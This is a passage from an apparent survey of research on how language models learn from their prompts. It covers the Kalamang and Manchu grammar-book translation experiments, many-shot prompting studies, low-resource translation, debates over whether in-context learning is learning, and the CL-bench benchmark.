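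The last two rows of the table also fit poorly with the vocabulary account. The prompt with the whole book, including its explanations, covered slightly fewer words than the prompt without the explanations, yet it scored three points higher for translation into Kalamang. The explanations may have helped, since translating into Kalamang requires producing the endings that the book describes. But the whole-book prompt also kept the word-by-word labels, which could account for the difference.

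A separate experiment showed that little of the score depends on reading explanations. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentences, without the explanations. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, only 0.2 below Gemini with the whole book. Into English, it scored 28.6, compared with Gemini's 34.4. With the 400 additional sentence pairs, it scored 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

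Fine-tuning Gemini itself on the same sentences worked badly. It scored 20.2 into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 when the same sentences were in its prompt, perhaps because the model had already been through so much instruction training. (Others have compressed the Kalamang book or trained it into a model's weights by different methods, as in *Cartridges* and *SIEVE* (2026).)

### Other languages and other tasks

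A hundred easy sentences in one language are weak evidence, so Aycock and colleagues repeated the ablation with Nepali and Guarani, using 1,012 standard test sentences. Gemini could already translate both languages to some extent. The Nepali grammar changed its scores by less than a point. The Guarani grammar lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone gave 25.8 and the explanations alone 19.3. A long document can evidently impair a skill the model already has.

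Hus and Anastasopoulos found something similar with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the same period. Shaw and colleagues report that, for 13 of the 16 languages tested, the model did better with only a dictionary and sentence pairs than when it also had the full grammar book.

Shaw and colleagues suspected that the test sentences were partly responsible for this. A model might need only the grammar's examples to translate sentences that resemble them, but it might need the rules when the subject is unfamiliar. They had native speakers translate two sets of 1,000 sentences into Kanuri, one built around dictionary words and the other around health and humanitarian terms. Giving the model the grammar worked better than giving it no material, but the grammar was a poor substitute for sentence pairs, even for the specialized sentences. Human judges also found the model better at conveying meaning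 than at producing grammatical Kanuri.

Translation might be the wrong task for a grammar book, so Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In the first, it had to choose between a genuine Kalamang sentence and one with some of its words out of order. In the second, called glossing, it received a Kalamang sentence with its English translation and had to label each part of the Kalamang sentence, as in "dog, already, fish + object, bite".

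The examples were still more useful than the explanations. In glossing, Gemini labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. When it had to tell a real sentence from a completely shuffled one, it scored up to 18 percentage points higher with the examples than with the explanations.

The best results came from adding a summary of grammatical features to the examples. The researchers built it from Grambank, a database in which linguists record whether each language has features such as definite articles. With the summary, glossing accuracy rose 0.7 points to 46.1%, and accuracy at picking the real sentence rose by up to three points. Aycock and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use grammatical information when it is in the right form. But the gains are small, and the glossing test has only 447 words,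 so 0.7 points amounts to a few labels. The summary is also about 68,000 words long, because it explains every feature in detail.

### Manchu and the cipher

Gemini may not have used the explanations because it could not find the relevant ones among 80,000 words. The Manchu study by Pei and colleagues largely avoids this problem. Their program split each word into a stem and suffixes, then included in the prompt only the dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar excerpts that applied to the sentence being translated. They added one kind of material at a time and kept the best version at each stage.

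The scores below are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translating 337 sentences into English. The last column measures how close in meaning each translation is to the reference, where 100 means identical.

| Added to the prompt | chrF | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Words split into stems and suffixes | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Dictionary entries | 31.8 | 58.9 |
| Explanations of suffixes | 32.9 | 59.8 |
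| Fixed phrases | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| Ten similar example sentences | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| Grammar excerpts with examples | 33.8 | 60.4 |
| Instructions to analyse the sentence step by step | 33.4 | 59.0 |

Dictionary entries produced most of the improvement. Similar example sentences added another point of chrF, whereas ten random ones added only 0.2. The grammar excerpts made almost no difference. Step-by-step analysis made the translations worse, and Pei and colleagues found that the model carried mistakes from the intermediate steps into the translation.

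Their summary, "grammars hardly help", slightly understates how much grammar helps, because some of it was already in the dictionary. When GPT-4o had only the word entries, it translated the sentence *gvsai ejen jiha* as "the ruler of the banner comes". With the suffix list, which includes the grammatical rule that *-ha* marks a completed action, it changed "comes" to "came". With the list of fixed phrases, it recognized *gvsai ejen* as a military rank and produced the correct translation, "the Lieutenant-General came". The prompt already contained many of the most important rules before the researchers added the grammar books.

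The order of the stages also affects how much each resource seems to help. Each row shows what a resource adds to everything above it, so a resource near the bottom has less room to improve the result. Grammar might have shown a larger gain if it had come before the example sentences.

Unlike Kalamang, Manchu was an official language of China's Qing dynasty, so the models' training data probably included some of it. To remove that advantage, Pei and colleagues enciphered the Manchu. They replaced each vowel with the next one, with *u* wrapping around to *a*, and did the same with the consonants, so *amban* became *encep*. They applied the cipher to the test sentences, the dictionary and the example sentences, and left the English alone. A model could still look up *encep* in the altered dictionary, but anything it had learned about *amban* in training was of no obvious use.

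Every model's score fell. The drop was noticeable for DeepSeek-V3 and small for the rest. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model and may have trained on more Manchu than the others. So most of the performance came from the material in the prompt.

With only word entries in the prompt, GPT-4o translated *mini morisa be ganabufi* as "After my horses were fetched". It got the plural right, although the prompt did not include the rule that *-sa* marks the plural. When the same words were in cipher, it wrote "My horse was caused to fetch". The model had learned the suffix in training but could not recognize it in cipher.

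The cipher changes the spelling but leaves Manchu's word order and use of suffixes intact. Turkish, Japanese and Korean are similar in both, so a model that has learned those languages can guess much of the grammar. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to languages with a different structure. A model that reasons at length might also notice the cipher's regular shift and undo it, so repeating the test with a current system would require a harder cipher.

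The researchers also turned a skill that one model had only while reading its prompt into a lasting part of another model's weights. They had DeepSeek-V3 translate 42,240 Manchu sentences with the dictionary and similar examples in its prompt, then trained a small model, with about 300 million weights, on the results. When trained only on the 3,520 genuine sentence pairs, the small model was almost useless. With enough of DeepSeek's translations added, it performed about as well as Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and the full prompt.

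### Models that reason before they answer

All the models in the Kalamang and Manchu ablations date from 2024 or earlier, and most answered without much reasoning. Newer models can write out a long analysis before answering, which is roughly what a human does with a grammar book. Two studies from June 2026 tested whether this makes the grammar book's explanations more useful.

Šnajdr and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, to translate unfamiliar languages using reference material. The model wrote out its reasoning before each translation. Kalamang was one of the languages they kept for testing. To see what each kind of material contributed, they trained a separate version of the model without it and also left it out of the test prompts.

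| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang (chrF) | Into English (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Without grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Without sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Without dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Even a model trained to use such material gained little from the grammar passages. Šnajdr and colleagues suggest that it might be unable to extract the useful information. The result is weaker evidence about grammar books as a whole, because each prompt contained only two passages, which a program chose by matching their text to the sentence to be translated.

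The material as a whole still made a large difference. For a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the model wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without the material and "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with it.

The other study came partly from the Manchu researchers. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, tested six models with up to 31 billion weights on Xibe, whose written form is almost identical to Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. They ran a comparison missing from Aycock and colleagues' experiment: a dictionary alone against the same dictionary with grammatical rules. They chose only rules that applied to the sentence. A third prompt organized the same rules into a guide that explained, word by word, how the sentence fitted together, with blanks for the model to fill in. These are the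 chrF scores for four of the models:

| Model | Xibe: dictionary | + rules | + guide | Chintang: dictionary | + rules | + guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.6 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 17.9 | 29.8 |

The rules helped the two largest models slightly in both languages. Each of the four smaller models did worse with them on at least one language, in one case by only a tenth of a point. Larger models may be better at using written rules, and if so, the largest current systems could gain considerably more from a grammar book than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. But six models are too few to establish a trend, and neither study tested a frontier model.

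The guide helped much more than the list of rules, especially for Chintang. But linguists had already labelled every word in the test sentences and recorded which words belonged together, and a program turned their labels into the guide. So the model didn't have to decide which verb a word was the object of.

When Pei and colleagues trained smaller models to write the analysis themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. One Xibe sentence describes shutting one's ears while stealing a bell. A trained model quoted the right rule for the object marker but attached "ears" to the wrong verb, producing "He is robbing small bells at the ear."

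These results narrow Aycock and colleagues' conclusion. They suggest that models can use grammatical explanations once someone has worked out the structure of the sentence, and that working it out is the hard part. *Reasoning over Grammar* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues with similar results. They tested finding the right rule separately from applying it, and models had trouble finding the rule and also struggled to apply complicated ones.

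### Learning a language or looking things up

In these experiments, a model with the Kalamang book in its context may have learned some Kalamang, or it may only have looked up words and copied the patterns of similar sentences. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, but simple look-up can't explain all of the results.

A program that replaces each word with its dictionary entry scores 18.9 when translating into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 29.1 with only the word list in its prompt, so the model must have been doing more than substitution. Translation can also require choosing between a word's meanings, as in the Manchu sentence *se udu oho*. In the dictionary, *se* can mean a year or raw silk, *udu* can mean "how many" or "although", and *oho* can mean an armpit or be a form of the verb "to be". From these entries, GPT-4o produced "How many are the years?" The reference translation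 was "How many years old?"

Choosing well among dictionary senses takes skill, but the model probably learned most of that skill in training, including what people tend to ask about and which combinations of meanings make sense. The dictionary supplied facts, and the model applied a procedure it already had to them.

It is harder to tell whether the model also learned rules, because examples teach grammar too. Someone who has read a few hundred Kalamang sentences will notice that the verb comes last and that *=at* goes on objects, even without reading the chapter on it. Aycock and colleagues' results therefore show that the model learned little from explanations, but it may still have learned a fair amount of grammar from examples. The researchers suggest that language models may differ from people in this respect, since people tend to learn such tasks faster from worked examples with explanations,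 but the models did better with plain sentence pairs.

The mistakes suggest that any grammar the model learned was shallow. With the whole book in its prompt, Gemini translated a sentence meaning "He has a kidney-disease" as "He/She is not sick". It reversed the meaning and copied "He/She" from the style of the grammar book's translations. With only the examples, it wrote "He is sick". With only the explanations, it treated the Kalamang word for planing wood as a woman's name.

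Aycock and colleagues limit their conclusion to translation and say that their results don't show that language models can't understand books in general. Most of their experiments used one model, none of the researchers speaks Kalamang, and their best scores were far below Gemini's on the same sentences in languages like German and French. The Manchu study covers only translation from Manchu into English.

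A more decisive experiment would give the model a word list and a rule, withhold every example that follows the rule, and test the model on sentences that require the rule. Invented languages make this easier, because a researcher can control exactly which rules and examples the model sees. According to Šnajdr and colleagues, Marmonier and colleagues (2025) found that models have a measurable ability to learn invented languages from descriptions of their grammar. Training the models to reason step by step greatly improved this ability, but they still had trouble generalizing to complicated constructions. So models can probably learn simple rules from prose, even though this ability contributes little to their scores on Kalamang.

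## Controlled experiments: learning from hundreds or thousands of examples

Models benefited more from Kalamang example sentences than from explanations, so one might expect many more examples to help further. Putting hundreds or thousands of worked examples in a prompt is called many-shot prompting, a name that comes from a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 paper's results as strong gains across many tasks, sometimes close to those of specialized systems, although performance did not always keep rising as the prompt grew.

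The usual alternative is to fine-tune a model on the same examples. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customer messages, each labelled with the problem it describes. If the bank fine-tunes a model on them, later queries don't need to include the messages, so they are short and take little compute. If it instead puts all 1,000 messages before each new query, the model has to attend to a long prompt for every answer, even if the bank saves the processed examples and reuses them.

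The two methods are more similar mathematically than they appear. According to *Learning without training* (2025), a model gives the same output for a question with context as it would for the question alone after a small change to some of its weights. But this change isn't stored, and it differs from one context to another.

### What a thousand examples add

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested many-shot prompting mainly on models with about 7 billion weights, such as versions of Meta's Llama 2. These models are long out of date, so their exact scores are only of historical interest. Most tasks involved sorting short texts into categories. In one dataset, Banking-77, the model had to assign a customer's message to one of 77 categories, such as "top up failed" or "lost or stolen card". The researchers allowed only valid labels as answers,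 so a model's score could not improve simply because it gave fewer invalid answers. They tested each model on 250 items per dataset and averaged the results over ten random selections of examples.

A Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token window gained an average of 36.8 points of accuracy across five datasets when the number of examples in its context rose from 10 to 1,000. The window held almost 3,000 messages from the Banking-77 dataset, at about 27 tokens per example. The one-million-token windows of late 2026 would hold all 10,003 of the dataset's training examples.

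With so many examples in the prompt, the choice of examples mattered much less. The researchers compared random examples with ones chosen by BM25, a program that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. On Banking-77, using BM25 instead of random selection raised the score by 51.5 points when the prompt contained one example, but by only 4.9 points when it contained 1,500. A random set of 1,500 contains about 19 messages per category, so it will probably include something close to the query.

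Randomly reordering the examples also mattered less when there were more of them. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But sorting the examples by label was harmful. On Clinic-150, which has 151 categories, it lowered one model's score by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples in the prompt. Sorting puts about eight examples of the same category in a row, so most examples have no neighbour with a different label. Bertsch and colleagues infer that the model needs to process examples with different labels close together.

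They also gave Clinic-150 to two much stronger models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. Both improved at first, then levelled off fairly early. In these runs the models could give invalid labels, and part of the improvement came from giving fewer of them. Learning which labels are valid is closer to learning a list of facts than to learning how to classify.

### Looking up cases or building a rule

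A model could use 1,000 labelled messages in two ways. It could combine them into a general rule for telling the categories apart, or it could find the few messages most like the new one and copy their label. Bertsch and colleagues suspected that long prompts mostly help with the second, and tested this by restricting attention between the examples:

1. In an ordinary prompt, each example can draw on every example before it, so the model could refine a rule as the examples accumulate.
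2. The researchers divided the examples into blocks. An example could draw only on earlier examples in its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt.
3. The query at the end could still draw on all the examples.
4. The researchers first varied the block size while keeping the examples the same. Then they kept the block size fixed and added more blocks.

On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples gave 95% of the accuracy of ordinary attention. Blocks of fewer than 10 gave almost none, so the model needed some nearby examples to make sense of each one. Once blocks had about 10 examples, adding more blocks raised accuracy dramatically, though this did little to improve how the model processed each example. The researchers conclude that extra blocks help because they give the model a larger number of relevant examples to find, not because it learns a better boundary between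 the categories.

This is good evidence that examples do not need direct links to distant examples, but the network could still be building a rule from all of them. The query still had access to every example, and a network can combine them at that point, as the one-layer regression network described earlier does. Information could also pass indirectly from one block to the next through the network's layers.

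Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested for lookup more directly, by removing examples. For each query, they made one prompt without the 10% of examples most similar to it and another without the 10% least similar. They did this at seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and averaged the ratio of the scores:

ratio = (1/7) Σ (score without the least similar) / (score without the most similar)

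If a model scores 80 without the least similar examples and 64 without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.25, which suggests that it relies on similar examples. Classification tasks had clearly higher ratios than almost all other tasks. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so losing the right label does not fully explain it. In a further test on Banking-77 and Clinic-150, two models with about 70 billion weights did nearly as well with only the most similar 10% of examples as with the full set.

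The researchers then built a benchmark, ManyICLBench, with five "similar-sample" tasks, mostly classification, and 11 "all-sample" tasks with ratios close to 1, such as mathematics problems and summarization. The table gives average scores for four of the 12 models they tested, by prompt length in tokens.

| Model | Similar-sample: 1k | 16k | 64k | 128k | All-sample: 1k | 16k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
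| GLM-4 9B | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

For these models, scores on the similar-sample tasks rose steeply up to about 16,000 tokens, then more slowly up to 64,000. On the all-sample tasks, the largest improvement in the table is about three points.

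The name "all-sample" is therefore too strong. A ratio of 1 would be expected if the model needed every example equally, but also if it ignored them all. The flat scores fit the second explanation at least as well. Zou and colleagues also compared unique examples with repeated ones and found that the unique ones helped little on some of these tasks. So the benchmark is more reliable at identifying tasks that models solve by lookup than tasks in which they build a rule from many cases.

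Very long prompts could also damage existing skills, as the Guarani grammar did. With shorter prompts, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that there are 36 ways to choose two things from nine. With 128,000 tokens of examples in its prompt, it answered 42, and on other problems it got stuck repeating itself. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on long texts. Newer models may well have had more.

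### Examples that show the working

Nearly all the examples in these experiments gave only a question and an answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used examples that also included the reasoning, such as the steps of a geometry solution. They gave models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights up to 128 examples at a time and tested them on mathematics and on questions about detective stories.

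As the number of examples grew, models that answered without an extended reasoning stage became erratic and often did worse, while models trained to reason before answering mostly improved. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3 14B, improved from 66.2% to 73.1% accuracy on geometry when it was given 128 examples instead of 16, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. When the researchers turned off its reasoning stage, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples.

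Prompts containing the questions most like the query did better than prompts containing the least similar ones on Banking-77, but consistently worse on mathematics and detective stories, perhaps because two problems can look alike but need different methods. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues found the reverse for classification. Chung and colleagues raised one mathematics score by up to 5.42 points by arranging 64 examples so that the subject changed gradually.

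Chung and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples and do more than match patterns. The results are evidence against the models simply looking up examples on the same topic, but a model could still be finding an example that uses a similar method, even if the question looks different. The model could also solve most of the geometry problems with 16 examples, so a gain of seven points may reflect better use of a skill it already had. The models tested were also much less capable than the best models of 2026.

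Whether a model copies from similar examples seems to depend partly on its training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports on four open models fine-tuned with examples in their prompts, for translation and for turning questions into database queries. Models trained with random examples gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained with similar examples became more likely to copy from them, and did worse when nothing similar was available. Training with a mixture of random and similar examples avoided both problems. Developers may therefore be able to strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to copy, so it may not be a permanent limit on in-context learning.

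### Low-resource translation

Zou and colleagues found no clear trend when they gave models more translation examples, and two studies from 2026 reached rather different results. In the more encouraging one, *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, on ten languages with little training data, using up to 1,000 sentence pairs. Gemini did best. Its scores for translating from English into these languages rose by 3.7 to 35.6 chrF++ points when the number of examples increased from zero to 1,000.

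Part of that gain came from cues. Tamazight benefited most from the first example, perhaps because the test uses the Tifinagh alphabet and one example is enough to show which alphabet the answer should be in. The results for Oro, a Nigerian language, look more like learning, because Gemini's score kept rising as examples were added, from 23.3 with five random examples to 31.6 with 50 and 42.9 with 1,000.

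The table gives Gemini's average over the ten languages.

| Examples | Random | Chosen by BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty relevant sentence pairs worked about as well as 250 random ones, which again suggests that a model relies mainly on the examples closest to its task. Relevant and random selection were bound to give similar results at 1,000 pairs, because the pool had only 1,012 sentences and both prompts contained nearly all of them.

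The examples and the test text both came from Wikipedia. When Lu and colleagues used Bible verses as examples instead, scores levelled off or fell as they added more verses. Efik and Ibibio, also from Nigeria, did better with the Bible than other languages did. A model that had learned a language's grammar from the verses should have been able to use it on other subjects, although it would still have lacked their vocabulary.

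Salim and colleagues tested up to a million tokens of examples for Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. Performance stopped improving at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. It dropped when the examples filled between half and all of the window, in some cases below the score with no examples. One possible reason for the difference is that they used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, whereas Lu and colleagues got their best results from large commercial ones. Salim and colleagues also took their examples from different sources than the test sentences.

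They compared prompts made of sentence pairs to prompts made of instructions and answers written only in the target language. The single-language text worked about as well as at least one of the two kinds of sentence pairs, so the models may have gained as much from seeing ordinary Javanese as from seeing how it corresponds to English. But the comparison isn't entirely equal, because sentence pairs contain about half as much Javanese as single-language text of the same length.

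### The same examples in the weights

Bertsch and colleagues got the highest accuracy on most of their datasets by fine-tuning all of a model's weights on far more examples than its context window could hold. With fewer examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. But a fine-tuned model costs much less to run, so the researchers say fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if running costs matter most.

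Lu and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, to translate English into Efik. One version used 250 sentence pairs and another used all 1,012. They then tested each version with relevant pairs in its prompt and scored the translations with chrF++.

| Version of the model | No examples | 5 | 25 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
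| Original | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

With 25 examples in its prompt, the original model did slightly better than the version that had trained on the entire pool and had no examples. The original model needed access to the whole pool, because BM25 selected a different 25 examples for each sentence. If an auditor tested both models with no examples in their prompts, the fine-tuned one would look 7.5 points better at Efik, even if the original was about to be run with access to the pool. Adding examples to the prompt also helped the fine-tuned model, so it had not learned everything useful from them during training.

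The two methods can also lead a model to generalize differently. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared them on datasets isolated from the models' existing knowledge. Given the same data, models usually generalized more flexibly when it was in their prompts than when they had trained on it, with some exceptions. The researchers then had models write out inferences from the material in their prompts and added these to the training data, which made fine-tuning generalize better.

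### Whether this counts as learning

A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to cases that look unlike its examples. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, makes this part of the definition. The error of a learner f on a dataset D is the share of cases in which its answer differs from the correct one, c(x):

error(f, D) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[f(x) ≠ c(x)]

The term 1[…] is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. f counts as having learned only if its error stays below some limit with high probability, even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples.

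De Wynter tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt. In three of the tasks, the model had to decide whether a string contained an even number of zeros, whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a path through a maze was valid. Programs generated all the data, often from arbitrary symbols, so that a model could not rely on having seen the same items in training. For the shifted tests, de Wynter kept the rule but changed the probabilities that produced the strings, or features such as the size of the maze.

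For each task, the table gives the highest accuracy of any single model, the highest average accuracy across models with the same type of prompt, and the accuracy of the best of three older machine-learning methods.

| Task | Best single model | Best average | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Check a path through a network | 93% | 89% | – |
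| Check a vending machine's balance | 94% | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Complete a path through a maze | 83% | 77% | – |
| Check a sequence of stack operations | 92% | 73% | 72% |
| Check a path through a maze | 70% | 63% | – |
| Recognize a reversed string | 77% | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 20% | 16% | – |

Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and the best averages mostly came with 50 to 100 examples. But accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the model reasoned step by step. Models also scored very differently on tasks that the theory of computation treats as similar. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can both find a pattern and check a maze, yet the models' best averages on those two tasks were 31 points apart. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically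 a form of learning, but isn't robust, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt that may not hold elsewhere.

In one control, every example given to GPT-4o had a negative label, yet its average accuracy matched or exceeded its accuracy with the ordinary prompts. Examples that all have the same label give little information about where the boundary lies, so GPT-4o must have gotten much of its information from the task description or its training. This is evidence against the idea that the models inferred the rules from the examples, and it fits the theory of Wies and colleagues that examples mainly identify a task.

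Another control supports the opposite conclusion. De Wynter replaced the task description with random words, and with enough examples the models did about as well as with a proper description. They must then have worked out the task from the examples, although they might have done so by recognizing a familiar puzzle.

A defender can also object that the definition is stricter than the standard theory de Wynter adapts, because it requires success on a different distribution from the one the learner learned from, while the standard theory tests on the same one. The older methods also did worse on shifted data in every task but the one with zeros, yet few people would deny that a decision tree learns. The drop was also modest on average, and de Wynter describes the slopes as "slightly negative".

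The experiment also has limits that probably lower the scores. It excluded reasoning models, allowed only one model call per question, and counted answers in the wrong format as errors. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better, but to remain inconsistent across tasks and sensitive to shifted data. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, on de Wynter's Microsoft page, is slightly more positive, calling in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm, but limited". In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied a family of small models at different stages of training and reached a similarly intermediate conclusion. They found more than memorization, but not an independent algorithm for manipulating symbols.

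More recent systems can often infer an artificial rule, but they don't reliably keep using it. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested 105 model configurations, including frontier systems. The study defined a programming language with five kinds of instruction and listed all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long. A model received a few input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to predict the output for a new input.

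Because the list is complete, the researchers could calculate the ideal prediction for someone who expects short programs. Each program of length ℓ gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and any program that contradicts an example is excluded. If only two programs remain, of lengths 5 and 7, the shorter one has four times the weight, so its output gets a probability of 80%.

The best models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly, and larger models were generally more accurate. But after seeing another example, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one half as often as they switched from wrong to right. The ideal predictor did so only one-ninth as often, and it always recovered. A model that had firmly identified the rule would keep following it after another example that fits, so some of the correct answers were probably unstable guesses.

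Even the large models' probabilities were also far from the ideal ones. That is weaker evidence against learning, because nobody told the models about the programming language or that short programs were more likely. As Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge, a model might update sensibly from different starting assumptions and still score badly. Their prompts contained only a handful of examples, so the instability might shrink with hundreds.

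## Tests on material that no model was trained on

A model acquires a skill from its context only if it lacked the skill beforehand, and outsiders can seldom check this directly. Developers rarely publish their training text, and even if they did, searching it for exact wording would miss paraphrases. Tests that use Kalamang avoid this problem because the language is almost absent from the web. Testing whether a model can learn a company's procedures or a country's laws from a document requires material that is equally unfamiliar to the model.

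Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, collected such material in CL-bench, a benchmark released in February 2026. They call the ability it tests "context learning" to distinguish it from picking up a pattern from a few worked examples. Context learning is a form of in-context learning in the wider sense.

### Inventing, altering or finding the material

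Some of the material in CL-bench is invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, with its own precedents, or a programming language with new syntax. No model's training data can have included this material before its release. But people who invent a legal system usually borrow from real ones, so a model may correctly predict that a higher court can overrule a lower one without learning it from the prompt. Dou and colleagues also published their data, so the training data of any later model may include it.

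Experts altered other material, for example by changing a historical event, a mathematical definition or a technical specification. Pei and colleagues similarly enciphered Manchu. A model can still get part of the answer from memory, because the experts leave some of the material unchanged. Alteration can also make a model look worse at learning than it is. A model that gives the old definition may have understood the new one but failed to set the old one aside, like the fine-tuned Gemini model that sometimes gave Kaitlyn's memorized city. That failure matters to anyone relying on the model, but it is different from being unable to learn.

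The rest of the material is real but obscure or very recent, such as new product manuals and research findings. This kind is the most realistic, but it is also the hardest to confirm as absent from training data. A manual published last month is new to today's models, but next year's may be trained on it, and obscure texts appear in training data more often than one might expect. One grading item that Dou and colleagues quote requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, as stated in a source in the prompt, but a model could easily know that figure already.

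### How CL-bench works

The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. An average prompt is about 10,400 tokens long, and the longest, at 65,000, would fill less than a tenth of a one-million-token window. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. About half of the tasks build on earlier tasks from the same context. The prompt contains all the new information a task requires, so the model never has to search for anything.

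Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. The 31,607 rubrics, nearly 17 per task, cover facts, calculations, judgments, completeness and format. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, including its own. Dou and colleagues report that it agreed with two other models' grading more than 90% of the time, and that people who checked 100 of its decisions found over 90% of them accurate.

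In a test of whether prior knowledge was enough, GPT-5.1 attempted 1,000 tasks with their contexts removed and solved 0.9% of them. This is good evidence that the tasks depend on their contexts. For two reasons, it is weaker evidence that models have to learn new skills to solve them.

The strict scoring makes this control easy to pass, because a model could meet half the requirements from memory and still get zero for the task. A partial-credit score without the context would be a much better measure of what the model already knew.

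Removing the context removes the facts of the case as well as the rules. One task gives a table of an electron's positions in a magnetic field and asks for the angle at which the electron entered the field. Without the table, even a physics professor who knew the relevant physics would fail. A control that kept the facts and withheld only the rules would distinguish failures caused by missing facts from failures caused by not knowing the rules, at least for tasks in which the rules are new.

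### The scores

The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows the percentage that six of them solved with reasoning mode on.

| Model | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 21.1 |
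| GPT-5.2 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 | 18.1 |
| o3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.2 |

These scores are for models from early 2026, all of which have newer successors, so they don't show what the best systems can do now. Tencent and Fudan publish current scores on a public leaderboard, which the research institute Epoch AI uses for its own chart. A newer model doesn't necessarily score higher, since GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than the version before it. Dou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.2 losing track of long arguments and breaking constraints stated explicitly in the prompt.

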